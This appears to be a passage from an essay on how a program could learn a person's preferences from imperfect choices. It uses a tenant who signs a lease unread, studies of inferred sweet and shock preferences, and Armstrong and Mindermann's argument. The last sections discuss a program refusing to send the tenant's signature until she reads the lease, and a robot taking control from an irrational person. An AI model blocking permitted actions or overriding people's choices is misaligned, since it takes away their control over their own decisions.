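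The assumption also has to specify how much reflection is enough. Thinking about whether to read leases takes effort too, and the tenant may stop early for the same reason she doesn't read them. The program should accept her quick answer if avoiding effort is something she values, but urge her to think longer if the effort is a limit on her reasoning. However, it was asking her in order to find out which of these is true.

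### What onlookers agree on

A learner could instead rely on the judgements that people share about each other. The 47 choices between sweets that Liu and colleagues gave to language models came from *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017). In the original experiment, 85 students saw cards that each showed someone's choice between bags of sweets or sets of electric shocks. They ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one particular sweet, or a tolerance for one particular shock. Taking that sweet alone over a bag of four different sweets ranked as the strongest evidence. Taking it in a bag of four over a single other sweet was much weaker evidence, because almost anyone would take the bigger bag.

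Jern and colleagues' model infers preferences from choices by inverting the Boltzmann rule, with β = 1 and each option's value equal to the sum of its parts' values. It matched the students' ranking of sweets almost perfectly, but for shocks its correlation with the average ranking was lower, at 0.90. In another experiment, 30 people compared pairs of choices and treated a repeated choice as stronger evidence than a single one. If they had expected everyone to pick the best option every time, they would have learned nothing new from the repetition.

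People therefore seem to share the assumption that others usually, but not always, choose what they value more. A learner that makes this assumption can reject the idea that the tenant wants the opposite of everything she picks. The experiments don't show that the onlookers were right, since the choosers were hypothetical. Onlookers also had no chance to say whether someone's reluctance to make an effort was part of what she valued.

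Agreement was weaker when all the options were bad. The average correlation between one student's ranking and the group's was 0.90 for sweets but 0.76 for shocks. For 21 of the 39 students whose shock rankings the researchers analysed, one simple feature of the choice, such as the number of shocks accepted, predicted the ranking better than the model did. The best feature varied from student to student. The tenant's options, an hour of legal prose and the risk of a penalty, are also both bad, so onlookers may disagree about the tenant as well.

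They may also judge the tenant by their own habits. Whether they think she was sensible or careless not to read her lease may depend on whether they read their own. Jern and colleagues cite a study in which people's attitudes to political candidates influenced their guesses about what other voters thought of the same candidates. Shared judgement works best for plain errors, such as paying more for the same electricity, which hardly anyone needs a theory of mistakes to recognise.

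### Acting on a judgement of error

A program that decides a person's action is a mistake has a reason to prevent that action. Armstrong and Mindermann say a program overrides someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that function badly, as a manipulative advertisement does. They admit that the definition has no natural baseline, so a program that merely fails to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. They conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her, and note that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination.

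A program that treated the tenant's effort as a limit might refuse to send her signature until she had gone through every page. If the effort was actually something she wanted to avoid, this would leave her $45 worse off than the note would. If the program sent the note and her effort was in fact a limit, she would lose $30 compared with going through the lease, and if she didn't care about the terms, the note would waste $2.50. Letting her sign without the note could lose her as much as $60. The note therefore has the smallest worst-case loss, and choosing it doesn't require knowing why she signs. This calculation counts only the hour she would lose by being made to read, and she might put a much higher value on being able to sign when she likes.
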